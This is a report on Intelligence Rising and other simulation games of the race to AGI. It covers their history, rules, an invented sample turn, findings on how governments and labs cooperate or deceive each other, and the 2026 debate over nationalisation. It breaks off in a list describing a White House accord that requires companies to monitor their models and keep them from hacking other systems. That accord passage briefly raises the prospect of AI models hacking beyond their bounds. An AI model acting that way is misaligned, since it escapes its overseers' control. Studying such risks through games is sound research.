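# Simulation games of the race to artificial general intelligence: what they show about cooperation between governments and labs

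## What these games are and how they came about

In simulation games of the AI race, people play governments and technology companies competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The games' designers want to know how such actors behave when each believes that the first to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage over the rest. Companies compete with one another, as do states, above all the United States and China, and a state may also back its own companies against a rival's.

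The belief that the leader will gain a decisive advantage shapes behaviour whether or not it is true. If the leader wins everything, a company that spends a month on safety testing could be overtaken by a rival, and a government that expects to come second has a reason to interfere before the race ends. All of them might do better under an agreement to go slower, but each would have to trust the others to keep it. People have argued about this in writing for years. The games put people in the position of these companies and governments, with limited time and opponents who respond to their moves.

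The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed with collaborators outside academia. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Other groups have since built their own. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI and others play states, AI laboratories and the safety community. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, reports on the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as the US president's senior security advisers and work out a response to an AI crisis.

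The endpoint in Intelligence Rising is broader than AGI, and the game's designers call it radically transformative AI (RTAI). The *Intelligence Rising* web page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge defines RTAI as AI that could bring practically irreversible change. The change has to be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, and extreme enough either to radically alter the measures people use for human progress or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent. Gruetzemacher and a co-author had earlier compared transformative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine in how much it would change society, and RTAI to farming and the steam engine, the technologies behind the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

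In the game, RTAI is the top level of the technology tree, a map of research steps in which earlier steps unlock later ones. Teams can reach it by two routes. One is AGI, which the game defines more narrowly than usual as an agent that pursues goals. The other is a wide set of separate AI services, so a team can reach RTAI without anyone having built AGI.

### Decision games, tabletop exercises and wargames

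All these exercises descend from the wargames that the Prussian army began using to teach strategy around the turn of the nineteenth century. Business schools, hospitals and political scientists later took up role-play too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three formats, which differ a good deal in what they cost and what one can learn from them.

A decision game takes one or two hours. Participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do, and explain their reasons. Their answers usually don't affect the scenario, so nobody has to adjudicate (decide the results of actions). When answers do have consequences, the designers have generally fixed them in advance. Players have little freedom, but the format is cheap to run and yields usable data even over a video link. Designers sometimes use it to find out which scenarios are worth a longer game.

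In a tabletop exercise, people spend several hours playing decision-makers in an unfolding story, and each team's actions change the situation the others face. This requires a facilitator, who runs the session, narrates events and usually decides alone what results from each action. Some designers replace part of that judgement with rules, such as a matrix that scores an action by the resources a team puts behind it.

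Full-scale wargames run for several days, sometimes more than a week, and take months to prepare, sometimes a year or more. They often need many facilitators and note-takers, and a "white cell", a group whose only job is to adjudicate. But they model complicated interactions most closely and produce the most detailed data.

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and an abbreviated version about three; Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said that attempts to shorten it had not worked. Teams direct research and also write policy actions in their own words, which may be anything from a treaty offer to a cyberattack. One facilitator has the difficult job of ruling on these actions on the spot, which involves judgments about speculative computer science, corporate strategy and relations between great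 powers. Much of what happens in a game therefore depends on that person's view of the world.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Policy analysts who use wargames often want data instead. They may want to learn how experts think a problem works, compare decisions under different conditions, find new options or judge the choices that players make. CSER lists the game's first function as making RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies and to students of AI governance. The second is to pass on lessons from the research literature, and the third is to study how players think about the problem. The game can still produce insights, but its designers did not build it to measure how governments behave.

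### Why role-play suits the problem

One argument for using role-play is that other ways of anticipating the future of AI have weaknesses. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER and another designer of Intelligence Rising, reviews these methods and finds a characteristic fault in each. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to show than an algorithm. Books by single experts offer good arguments, but their predictions tend to be poor. Surveys of experts record their views but not their reasons, and the experts may all be wrong in the same way. Past trends are a limited guide to a technology that is still emerging. Most of these methods also leave the audience passive. Avin says this review led directly to the development of Intelligence Rising.

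A more positive argument appears in Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, the first published description of the game. They borrow three conditions from Parson, who had asked in 1996 what anyone can learn from a game. Role-play is appropriate, on his account, when

- key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors,
- the options open to those actors are ambiguous or poorly known, and
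- large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

From Armstrong, who compared forecasting methods, they add that the situation should involve large expected changes and a conflict between the decision-makers.

The AI race meets all five fairly easily. How much care a laboratory takes depends on how close it believes its competitor is, and the competitor is making the same guess about the laboratory. Nobody has a settled list of what a government can do when a company in its country approaches AGI. The government might regulate the company, subsidise it, take it over, negotiate with a rival state or try to sabotage that state's programme, and one expert working alone is unlikely to think through how each move would change the value of the others.

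Technological leaps and conflict, which Armstrong adds, both make games more useful. Forecasters who expect only small changes can extrapolate from the past and don't need a game, but they can't extrapolate through a technological leap. In a conflict, opponents provoke each other into moves that nobody would have written into a scenario beforehand. Avin and colleagues regard these unlikely turns as one of the main benefits of games. They cite an older finding that readers reject predictions that differ from their own but accept equally strange events once they have happened.

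These conditions are not very demanding, though, since most serious international crises would meet them. They mainly identify problems that other methods handle badly. Whether role-play accurately predicts what real decision-makers would do in such cases is a separate, empirical question.

### From a three-person role-play to a charity

Accounts of Intelligence Rising give different years for its beginning because they count from different events. The earliest is July 2017, when Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and tried out an AI strategy role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. There were three players, and CSER remarks that it "did not end well". CSER counts the stages of the tool's development from 2018, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues also give that year in their introduction, though their methods section starts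 with the 2017 session. Others give 2019, the year of the first structured version.

For about two years the game was free-form. Players chose their roles, which included heads of state, generals, technology executives, campaigners and United Nations officials, and could attempt whatever they liked. A facilitator decided the results, sometimes using a random number generator. A game ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each. The organisers asked players to be realistic but also to try some unlikely actions. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. By the time of the 2019 paper, the team had tested the game, mostly in this form, at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants.

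One of these games had three players, who acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a mostly contented population living on a universal basic income. Several sources had confirmed to the New York Times that somebody had built AGI, though their confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, and China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Such an ending gives people plenty to discuss, but it is much harder to compare with the ending of a game that had different roles, a different starting year and a different facilitator. Avin and colleagues conceded that patterns were difficult to identify in the free-form games.

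In late summer 2019, a larger group met at the Future of Humanity Institute for a five-day design workshop and produced the first tabletop version. It had four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies, along with a fixed technology tree and numerical scores for each team's resources. Because every session used the same roles and research paths, games could be compared with one another for the first time. The project had a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

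A second workshop followed at the same institute in February 2020, before the pandemic halted in-person games. The team rebuilt the game to be played over Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, and began testing this version in April 2020. They also simplified the technology tree and wrote down for the first time what counted as victory for a team and as defeat for everyone. In-person games resumed in 2022, some with the online materials open on players' laptops and phones. The facilitators found players in the same room more engaged and more inventive, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games tend to drift off to their emails. The facilitators judged that this difference did not directly affect the stories that emerged, and they pooled both kinds of game in their analysis.

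The 43 games in the study all come from this later period, and the core rules stayed much the same throughout. The study excludes the free-form events before 2020 and games with the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023. The policy tree sets out options for governing advanced AI, much as the technology tree sets out research.

By then the game had outgrown an academic project run partly by volunteers. The designers set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to take it over, and the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered the charity on 7 November 2022. Its purposes, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document*, are to educate the public, "particularly current and future decision makers", about transformative technologies, and to promote research that informs this education. Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements*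 (2024) records that nine original collaborators had transferred their rights in the game. It also reports at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, and about 50 games by April 2024, about 20 of them since the charity's registration. That total cannot include all of the early events, and it is not directly comparable with the study's 43 games, which include only sessions led by three senior facilitators.

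The charity had also begun a series of what it calls high-stakes games, meant to bring together important figures from industry, government and civil society. It had held two by April 2024 and planned a third for that July. The games were connected with a documentary film, and the charity had passed £150,000 in donations to a production company for the film.

Intelligence Rising is still the charity's main activity, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. The entry shows an income of £306,497 and spending of £220,105 for the year to April 2025. Brammer, Vora and colleagues write in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people have played the game. This looks low for the game's whole history, because 38 of the 43 games usually had 8 to 12 players and the other five, at conferences, had at least 20 each, which suggests a total of at least around 400.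 The figure may cover only the years under the charity.

Avin wrote that article with three co-authors. It presents Science 2030, a game modelled on Intelligence Rising that Google DeepMind helped to design. The game is about AI's effect on scientific research over the next five years, not a race to AGI. Staff from DeepMind, the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency were due to present it at SXSW London on 2 June 2026, in a session called *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

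## How a game of Intelligence Rising is played

The four teams in a standard game play the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. In the examples Gruetzemacher and colleagues give from their 43 games, the American company is Alphabet or Microsoft and the Chinese one is Tencent or Baidu. By March 2025, when Axios described the game, players could also play OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a large group could add a fifth team for Google or another company.

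Most teams have two or three people. In the 2019 tabletop version, each of the eight players had a named role. Each government team had a president and a defence minister, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory. Players received a sheet about their organisation and another about their character. The designers still ask people to act as their character might, even if they themselves would want something quite different to happen.

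The game has only four teams, although the problem it simulates involves most of the world. The designers defend this choice by pointing to early free-form games, in which they tried many other roles. Players who neither did advanced AI research nor governed anyone who did found little to do and rarely changed how a game ended. The facilitator now brings in other actors, for example by announcing that an outside laboratory has made a discovery or that a start-up has disrupted the market. Teams can also create new bodies during play, such as a joint safety laboratory, or merge if the facilitator accepts the move.

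### What happens in a turn

Each turn stands for two years and takes about half an hour. The designers' introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out a game of four to six turns. CSER says a game usually spans ten to fourteen years, which would be five to seven turns.

Each turn starts with negotiation. Players walk over to other teams (or open a private video call) to make offers, threats and promises. They then return to their own team and choose their moves without seeing anyone else's, so they can break a promise they have just made. Each team makes two decisions.

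Each team chooses two policy actions, and the slides suggest several resources for them. Hard power lets a team take military action. Soft power can shape public opinion, attract researchers or help to pass a law. Cyber power lets a team break into other teams' systems or defend its own. A team can also spend its budget on strengthening any of these powers or on hiring. The designers set the limit at two actions so that attention would be scarce. A US team that uses one action to try to win the next election and the other on disinformation has none left for a treaty with China.

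The other decision is how to allocate researchers. According to the slides, a team must assign all of them every turn, either to basic research or to the products and capabilities that earlier research has made possible. So a team that wants to slow the race has to move researchers to safety research or less dangerous products.

When all four teams have committed, the facilitator resolves their moves simultaneously and tells the story of the two years that have passed.

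Teams can keep their research and one of their two policy actions secret, and the facilitator resolves secret moves in private with the team concerned. Neither publishing research nor keeping it secret is clearly better. Once a team publishes a breakthrough, others can build on it, and several companies may then attempt the next step at once, while a team that keeps its result secret keeps its lead until someone steals it. Avin and colleagues designed the structured game to explore, among other questions, the choice between secrecy and publication and how other actors respond when they suspect a rival of secret work.

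### The technology tree

In 2019 the technology tree was a chart of boxes, one for each technology, arranged from left to right. Each box had products and capabilities attached to it, printed on cards that showed which technology they required and which scores they changed.

The slides show how this works with three cards from the first level of language research. A team begins with the general language model, which is basic research and adds one point of research talent. This unlocks prompt continuation, a product that adds one point to the budget, and automated propaganda, a capability that adds one point of soft power. Each turn, a company therefore has to choose between earning money from what it already has and looking for the next breakthrough. A government can find that the next step in ordinary commercial research has also produced a propaganda tool.

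The online version has a simpler tree with two lanes. One covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes rise through the tree's four numbered levels. Capabilities that matter mainly to states include automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, autonomous cyber weapons and autonomous weapon systems. The tree also includes safety technologies, which take research effort like everything else on it.

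At level four, basic research leads to RTAI, either as AGI or as the set of separate services. The game calls the latter Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's term. After the breakthrough, a team must still commit research effort to training and deploying the system, which gives rivals who learn of the breakthrough some chance to react.

The designers made research in the game move faster than they thought likely in reality. They wanted players to consider that progress might be faster than expected. For practical reasons, they also needed transformative AI to arrive while the game's political world still looked familiar.

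### Scores, concerns and elections

Each team has four scores: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Technologies and policy actions change these scores, and the facilitator consults them when deciding whether an action works. A fifth quantity, research capacity, determines how much a team can do on the technology tree. In the 43-game study, research capacity combines researchers, data and computing power.

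Many AI products also raise "concerns", harmful consequences that the designers wrote in advance and tied to particular applications. Players can reduce a concern by acting on it, for example with a law, but this uses one of their two actions. The company that launched the product earns the income, while a government usually has to deal with the harm. The designers intended this, because they already wanted to know in 2019 how far states would "pick up the tab" for harm done by their own national champions. The game is structured so that governments keep facing new concerns unless they regulate early or plan ahead.

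All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. It falls when nobody addresses a concern, and when the United States and China commit hostile acts against each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of a game in which it has dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

A US presidential election takes place every second turn, which is every four years in the story. The facilitator rolls dice to decide it, adjusting the odds for the economy, unrest over unemployment and any attempt by a foreign team to interfere. If the presidency changes hands, the same players continue as the new president, who may not support a treaty they had been negotiating under the previous one. The published rules contain no comparable event for China.

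### How a team wins and how everyone loses

The slides give two ways for a team to win:

- one of its four scores is 3 points above the next highest team's and stays there for a full turn, or
- it safely develops AGI or CAIS.

There are also two ways for everyone to lose:

- global stability reaches 0, or
- somebody develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures.

The first way to win represents what strategists call a decisive advantage. A state can gain it through armed force or hacking, and a company could in principle gain it through wealth alone. The delay of a full turn gives the other teams one chance to close the gap, either by raising their own score or by attacking the leader's. A team that sees a rival three points ahead in cyber power has two years of game time and two actions to respond.

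Cooperation alone does not meet any of these victory conditions. To win, a team has to build transformative AI or get far ahead of everyone else. A treaty can still help a team by maintaining stability or giving safety research time to catch up, and all four teams share an interest in avoiding the collective defeats.

### Dice and the facilitator's judgement

For most uncertain moves, the facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2019 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. If one success is enough to complete a project, one die gives a 33 per cent chance, three dice about 70 per cent and six dice about 91 per cent. Each extra unit of talent improves the chance by less than the one before, so a company with six units might prefer two projects with a 70 per cent chance each to one with a 91 per cent chance.

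Policy actions are harder to settle because players can attempt anything. The facilitator has to decide whether the action is possible, which score it depends on, how difficult it is and who could resist. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, facilitators usually require additional checks. One tests the country's internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress. Another sets the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a fight in the courts. Facilitators generally treat complete nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West, so a Chinese team can nationalise a company with one action, while an American team may fail after several rolls. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three senior facilitators didn't all handle nationalisation in the same way.

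A cyberattack also pits one team against another. The outcome depends on a dice roll and on how the attacker's cyber power compares with the defender's. If a company and its government expect an attack, they can use an action to pool their cyber power. This may raise their defence to the attacker's level or above it, but the attacker can still succeed with a good roll.

When a team deploys transformative AI at the end of the game, the safety roll decides whether the system is safe. In almost every game, the facilitator first explicitly offers the team the choice of delaying deployment. Safety technologies that teams have completed by the time of the roll improve the odds of a safe system, and a war can worsen the odds by destroying some of that work. How much these things change the odds is partly up to the facilitator, and the three differed on this too. Even after a well-verified agreement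 that nobody has tried to break, the facilitator will typically still roll, because nobody knows whether the safety research was good enough.

If more than one team deploys in the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three. A company that deploys because its rival is about to do so therefore makes a bad ending more likely, even if its own system is as safe as the rival's.

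Facilitators can use an optional procedure for treaties called the defection check. After the parties sign, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also indicates how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying compliance. For example, cheating is easy if the negotiators spent the whole turn on the wording of a pause and none of it on inspections. The check determines who breaks the treaty, and the other teams and the facilitator work out the consequences.

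### An invented turn

The following example turn is invented, including the starting scores and three simplifying rules: any research project needs only one success, both sides in a cyberattack roll one die per point of cyber power, and the defender wins ties.

In the third turn, China has 6 points of cyber power, Alphabet and the United States have 4 each, and Tencent has 3. Global stability is at 6. During negotiations, the American and Chinese presidents agree that both governments will put their own researchers on safety. Alphabet's chief executive tells the US president that the company is doing the same, which is partly true.

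The teams then commit their moves. Alphabet publicly puts two of its five units of research capacity into safety and secretly puts the other three into automated vulnerability discovery. Its two policy actions are a recruitment drive and a publicity campaign about responsible AI. Tencent puts all its research capacity into a product that automates customer service, and uses its actions to found scholarships and lobby for cheaper electricity. The US team passes a law against AI-generated disinformation, a concern left over from the previous turn, and asks the companies to admit government auditors. China publicly announces a national network security programme and uses its second action to secretly launch an operation to break into Alphabet and copy whatever its researchers are working on.

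Alphabet's secret project gets three dice, which come up 2, 5 and 3. The single success is enough, and the facilitator privately tells the team that its cyber power has risen to 5. She then has to decide whether the Chinese operation came before or after the discovery. Two years is a long time, so she rules that the hackers were still inside the network when Alphabet finished.

China rolls six dice against Alphabet's five and gets three successes to one. It copies the research and gains a point of cyber power, while Alphabet keeps its own copy and doesn't know about the theft. Under these rules China had about a 46 per cent chance of success. If Alphabet and the US government had pooled their cyber power, China would have faced nine dice and had about a 21 per cent chance. But Alphabet was hiding the project from the government, so it could hardly have asked for help protecting it.

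The public moves are simpler. China's security programme adds another point of cyber power and costs one point of budget. Alphabet's recruitment also costs a point of budget and adds one unit of research capacity. Tencent's product succeeds and earns it a point, but it also puts many people out of work, a new concern that no team has an action left to address. The American disinformation law passes, and the companies turn down the auditors. Everything else fails or changes no score.

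| Score | Before | After | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, cyber power | 4 | 5 | Secret research succeeded |
| China, cyber power | 6 | 8 | Stolen research and the public programme |
| China, budget | 5 | 4 | Cost of the public programme |
| Alphabet, budget | 6 | 5 | Cost of recruitment |
| Alphabet, research capacity | 5 | 6 | New researchers |
| Tencent, budget | 5 | 6 | Customer service product |
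| Global stability | 6 | 5 | Unaddressed unemployment |

China is now 3 points ahead of Alphabet, the next highest team in cyber power, and will win if the gap lasts another full turn. If the scores are on display, the American players can see that China's cyber power rose by two points and that the public programme explains only one of them. They might guess at a theft and start to wonder what Alphabet had that was worth stealing. One more point of cyber power for Alphabet would narrow the gap enough to deny China the win, so the US president has a motive to encourage the kind of research that the two governments had just agreed to play down. The president also faces an election next turn, and unemployment is rising.

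None of the four teams wanted this result. Three had acted on incomplete information. The Chinese team knew the most, but it would still have had to explain itself if the theft had come out during the next round of talks.

### What changed between versions

CSER lists five forms of the game for different audiences: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups, and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The important differences for anyone reading the results are between the 2019 tabletop game, the online game that followed, and the version with a policy tree.

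The 2019 game already had the two policy actions, the secret moves, the three powers and the budget. Its research resource was "talent", a limited number of AI researchers whom teams could hire or poach from each other. This reflected what the designers saw at the time, when the best researchers were gathering at DeepMind and attracting others. The game had "world chaos" instead of global stability, as a single measure of how unstable the world had become. It covered the harmful side effects of AI in general, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

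Players of that version had trouble with the technology tree. The number of available projects grew quickly as research progressed, and Avin and colleagues saw players respond by choosing at random, taking the first acceptable option or fixing on one distant technology. They thought the rules partly caused this, but that real decision-makers might be similarly overwhelmed if AI sped up AI research. The two-lane tree in the online game gives players fewer paths to compare. CSER says the later changes were meant to keep the game focused on its main purposes and make it easier to evaluate.

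The online game introduced the predefined concerns as well as the written victory and defeat conditions. The designers kept making small adjustments during the years of the 43-game study, and the terminology wasn't always consistent. For instance, the introductory slides show technologies with numbered levels but still call the research resource "AI talent". Computing power became so contentious in play that the designers added a separate mechanism for it after a participant asked for one.

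The designers have published much less about the 2023 version with the policy tree, which the 43-game study excludes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a significant design change that reflects how research on governing the most advanced AI had developed and settled, but they don't describe how it works in play. Technology Strategy Roleplay's report for the period to April 2024 mentions new standardised materials for players and facilitators but gives no rules. The charity also says it is committed to "controlled dissemination" of its proprietary resources. No rulebook or set of results for the policy-tree version appears to be public.

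The gap matters particularly for the findings about government players' policies. In the 43 games, these players had to invent policies from scratch in half an hour, with two actions to use, and the facilitators often found the results unimaginative. Players given a prepared set of policies might do better, or at least fail for different reasons.

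## Governments and companies on the same side of the race

Intelligence Rising puts each government and its country's company on separate teams, which are free to cooperate, ignore each other or fight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most of the 43 games, the states raced each other through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. Races purely between companies developed especially when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. In a "large minority" of games, the states raced each other directly, which often meant trying to nationalise the companies first because they were ahead in research.

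### How governments fall behind

In the early turns, governments tend to use their actions to address the harm from one product while the company moves on to the next technology. The designers built this lag into the rules, so it is less informative than how the players dealt with it.

Government teams mostly worked on problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. Others aimed their policies at national advantage. Even governments that planned ahead often hadn't planned for progress as fast as the game's.

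In some games, a government took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then drifted towards other goals. The facilitators think real governments could do the same after their first burst of AI policy, and that it might take a serious accident to make them focus on safety again.

Players also rarely noticed how early choices would limit later ones. For example, a government that doesn't ask for inspectors in the second turn will have to negotiate for them in the fifth, when the company is richer, closer to RTAI, and has more to hide.

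### Blocs along national lines

The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team, although the facilitator had presented them as separate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Their players spent most of their turns around the same table and planned their actions together, and the company generally did what the state asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as a degree of implicit nationalisation throughout the game. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so this unity partly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

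An American bloc took more work to form. The US team would spend the early turns trying to persuade the company to join forces or at least agree on a strategy. By the middle of the game, this often led to a joint body, such as an industry collaboration on safety or a public-private partnership to develop new capabilities. Ties grew closer towards the end, when China would nationalise Tencent or Baidu, and the United States might take a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or set up a partnership to build and deploy transformative AI. Complete nationalisation of an American company was less common, and US teams that attempted it typically did so late in the game.

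The blocs kept some contact with each other. Company teams spent a fair amount of time telling their own government and the rival one that AI safety mattered. They sometimes backed this up with their own safety research or a joint organisation with a government. Chinese government players also approached American companies about safety.

### What American companies want in return

A US president in the game can't simply give orders to a technology company. By the later turns, the company may have at least as much research capacity as the government, and as much cash as the government could spend on AI. The government therefore has to offer something, often favourable regulation.

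Autonomous weapons are the clearest case. The US government wants them but has fewer AI researchers than the company, so it asks the company to develop them. The players on the company team then argue among themselves, and sometimes they refuse. In quite a few games they have agreed in exchange for government resources. Many times, a company that objected to such weapons has done the research in secret as part of a deal, so the government got the weapons while the public still believed the company had scruples.

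As companies approached RTAI, they either ignored safety until the very end or pressed governments to invest in it. They didn't want to pay for safety alone while a competitor spent everything on capabilities.

The resulting partnerships often left the company with the final decision to deploy RTAI, while the state kept its armed forces and could use them to protect the company. This is a poor bargain for a government that worries about safety, because it ends up defending a project it can't stop. Players very rarely brought up the Defense Production Act, an American law that Gruetzemacher and colleagues see as a way for the government to take over a company's operations on national security grounds. The facilitators think companies escaped it because they had become so rich and influential by then.

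Facilitators usually impose extra checks on American nationalisation, which also gives US players a good reason to settle for a partnership. The games are therefore better evidence of how people bargain once nationalisation is difficult than of how difficult it would really be.

Many players objected to the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to determine the future by itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this objection may reflect a realistic view of markets, but they suspect it also reflects a failure of imagination, and they cite the East India Company's dominance in the eighteenth century.

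### What companies keep from their governments

Because teams can research in secret, a government often knows only what its company chooses to reveal. Deception was common in most games and on all sides, but American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty to stop advancing AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. In the study's preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

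This makes bad policy more likely even when the government players are competent. A president who believes the company is two steps from RTAI may spend a turn on unemployment, when the company will be ready to deploy by the end of that turn. The president may also promise a rival state restraint that the company is already ignoring.

Players rarely made audits a priority, even though audits are the obvious remedy. The study doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that an audit would use one of the government's two actions on a danger nobody could yet see, while other harms were already reducing global stability. The facilitators came to believe that governments need their own technical staff and a view of AI that doesn't depend on company lobbyists.

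### What elections do to the American bloc

The US team also has to deal with a presidential election every second turn. Before an election, it sometimes used all its actions to help re-elect the president or elect a successor from the same party. AI was an issue in these elections from the first or second turn, but it decided them in only a few games, near the end.

The facilitators regard a change from a Democratic to a Republican president as the most disruptive election result. The new president often abandoned the previous strategy, other states could no longer rely on American promises, and these games tended to end badly. Government policy toward AI companies could change too, because decisions about how much freedom to give developers often followed party lines. An American company that disliked its bargain with the government therefore had some reason to wait for the next election,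 an option its Chinese competitor didn't have.

This is one of the weaker findings, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count the games in which it happened, and they say the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. They also found that even American players were bad at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so some of the disruption may come from players exaggerating the contrast. The more general point, that others discount a promise the next government may not keep, doesn't depend on which party wins.

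### Does nationalisation solve the coordination problem?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation "most effectively solves the coordination challenges" and offers the best chance of meeting the game's victory conditions, especially when combined with international agreements. They base this largely on China, which generally had more success at home in working towards safe RTAI because its companies were the easiest to nationalise.

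A single decision-maker within a country can share safety research between projects, use all the available cyber power for defence and stop one company from deploying early to beat another. It can also merge projects so that fewer systems have to be safe. If two American companies and one Chinese company are about to deploy, merging the American projects leaves two systems instead of three. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, this raises the chance that all are safe from 51 to 64 per cent. A single joint project between the two countries would raise it to 80 per cent.

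With these invented numbers, nationalisation achieves less than half of the possible improvement, and the rest requires cooperation between the states. In a standard game, with one company on each side, merging each company with its government might not reduce the number of systems.

What counts as success is also ambiguous, since a team can win through a decisive advantage without deploying safe RTAI. In one of the study's examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive lead. This solves China's internal coordination problem but creates a serious problem for the United States. The facilitators also report that large gaps in hard or cyber power between the American and Chinese blocs destabilise the game and make a safe deployment less likely. The state that falls behind then has a motive to take over its own companies, which would turn a commercial race into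 one between two governments with armed forces.

The evidence for the claim is also hard to interpret. Facilitators ruled that nationalisation was easy for Chinese teams, and players tended to portray the Chinese government as careful about safety. If a cautious government with an obedient company does well, its caution may explain the result as much as its ownership of the company. Only a few games combined nationalisation with an international agreement, and some of those agreements still collapsed because of deception.

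In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues extend "nationalisation" to some public-private partnerships, but elsewhere they carefully separate the two. The difference matters because the state hasn't gained control over deployment, the most dangerous step, if the company keeps that decision, as it often did in American partnerships.

Governments did not necessarily do better by staying out. When both governments did little, American companies tended to get ahead, but safety problems often went unaddressed and China sometimes responded violently. China also attacked more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, so a race between companies can draw in states even if neither government has nationalised anything. The games give some support to the view that a government needs enough control over its companies to make its promises credible, which is a weaker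 claim than that it should own them.

### The argument outside the games

Nationalisation had become a subject of public debate by the autumn of 2026. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that a few very rich owners can't be trusted with it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. He begins with a proposal by Anthropic which, as he describes it, would have regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50, which is a hostile reading of a threshold for government intervention.

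Adam Thierer argues the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth, and that AI is only the latest example. This pattern is a reason to distrust general appeals to safety, but the appeal could still be right for AI, which might be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

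Other critics look at who would benefit. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the security and defence software company Palantir, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting government intervention to shift their legal liabilities, for instance over copyright, and to shore up their finances. The article points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for federal rules and more state involvement without mentioning nationalisation. Karp's book calls for a partnership between the state and the software industry, so he objects less to closer ties than to these companies' motives for wanting them. His suspicion fits the games, in which American companies usually wanted something in return for cooperating.

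President Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about the government investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was Intel, where the government had paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the common stock and received no board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, while a source said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion piece, objects even to stakes like these and accuses Trump's supporters of doing what they used to call socialism. But a small stake without a board seat would give the government a share of the profits and hardly any say over deployment, which would make it weaker than most partnerships in the games.

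The games give some support to Ackerman's worry about private control, since companies often made the final decisions. But a government that takes over an AI company still races the same rivals and has the same reasons to hurry.

### The White House accord

The closest real counterpart to the American bargain in the games is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called it "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary. The text says that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

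Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe four layers of control. Each company is to

- monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems,
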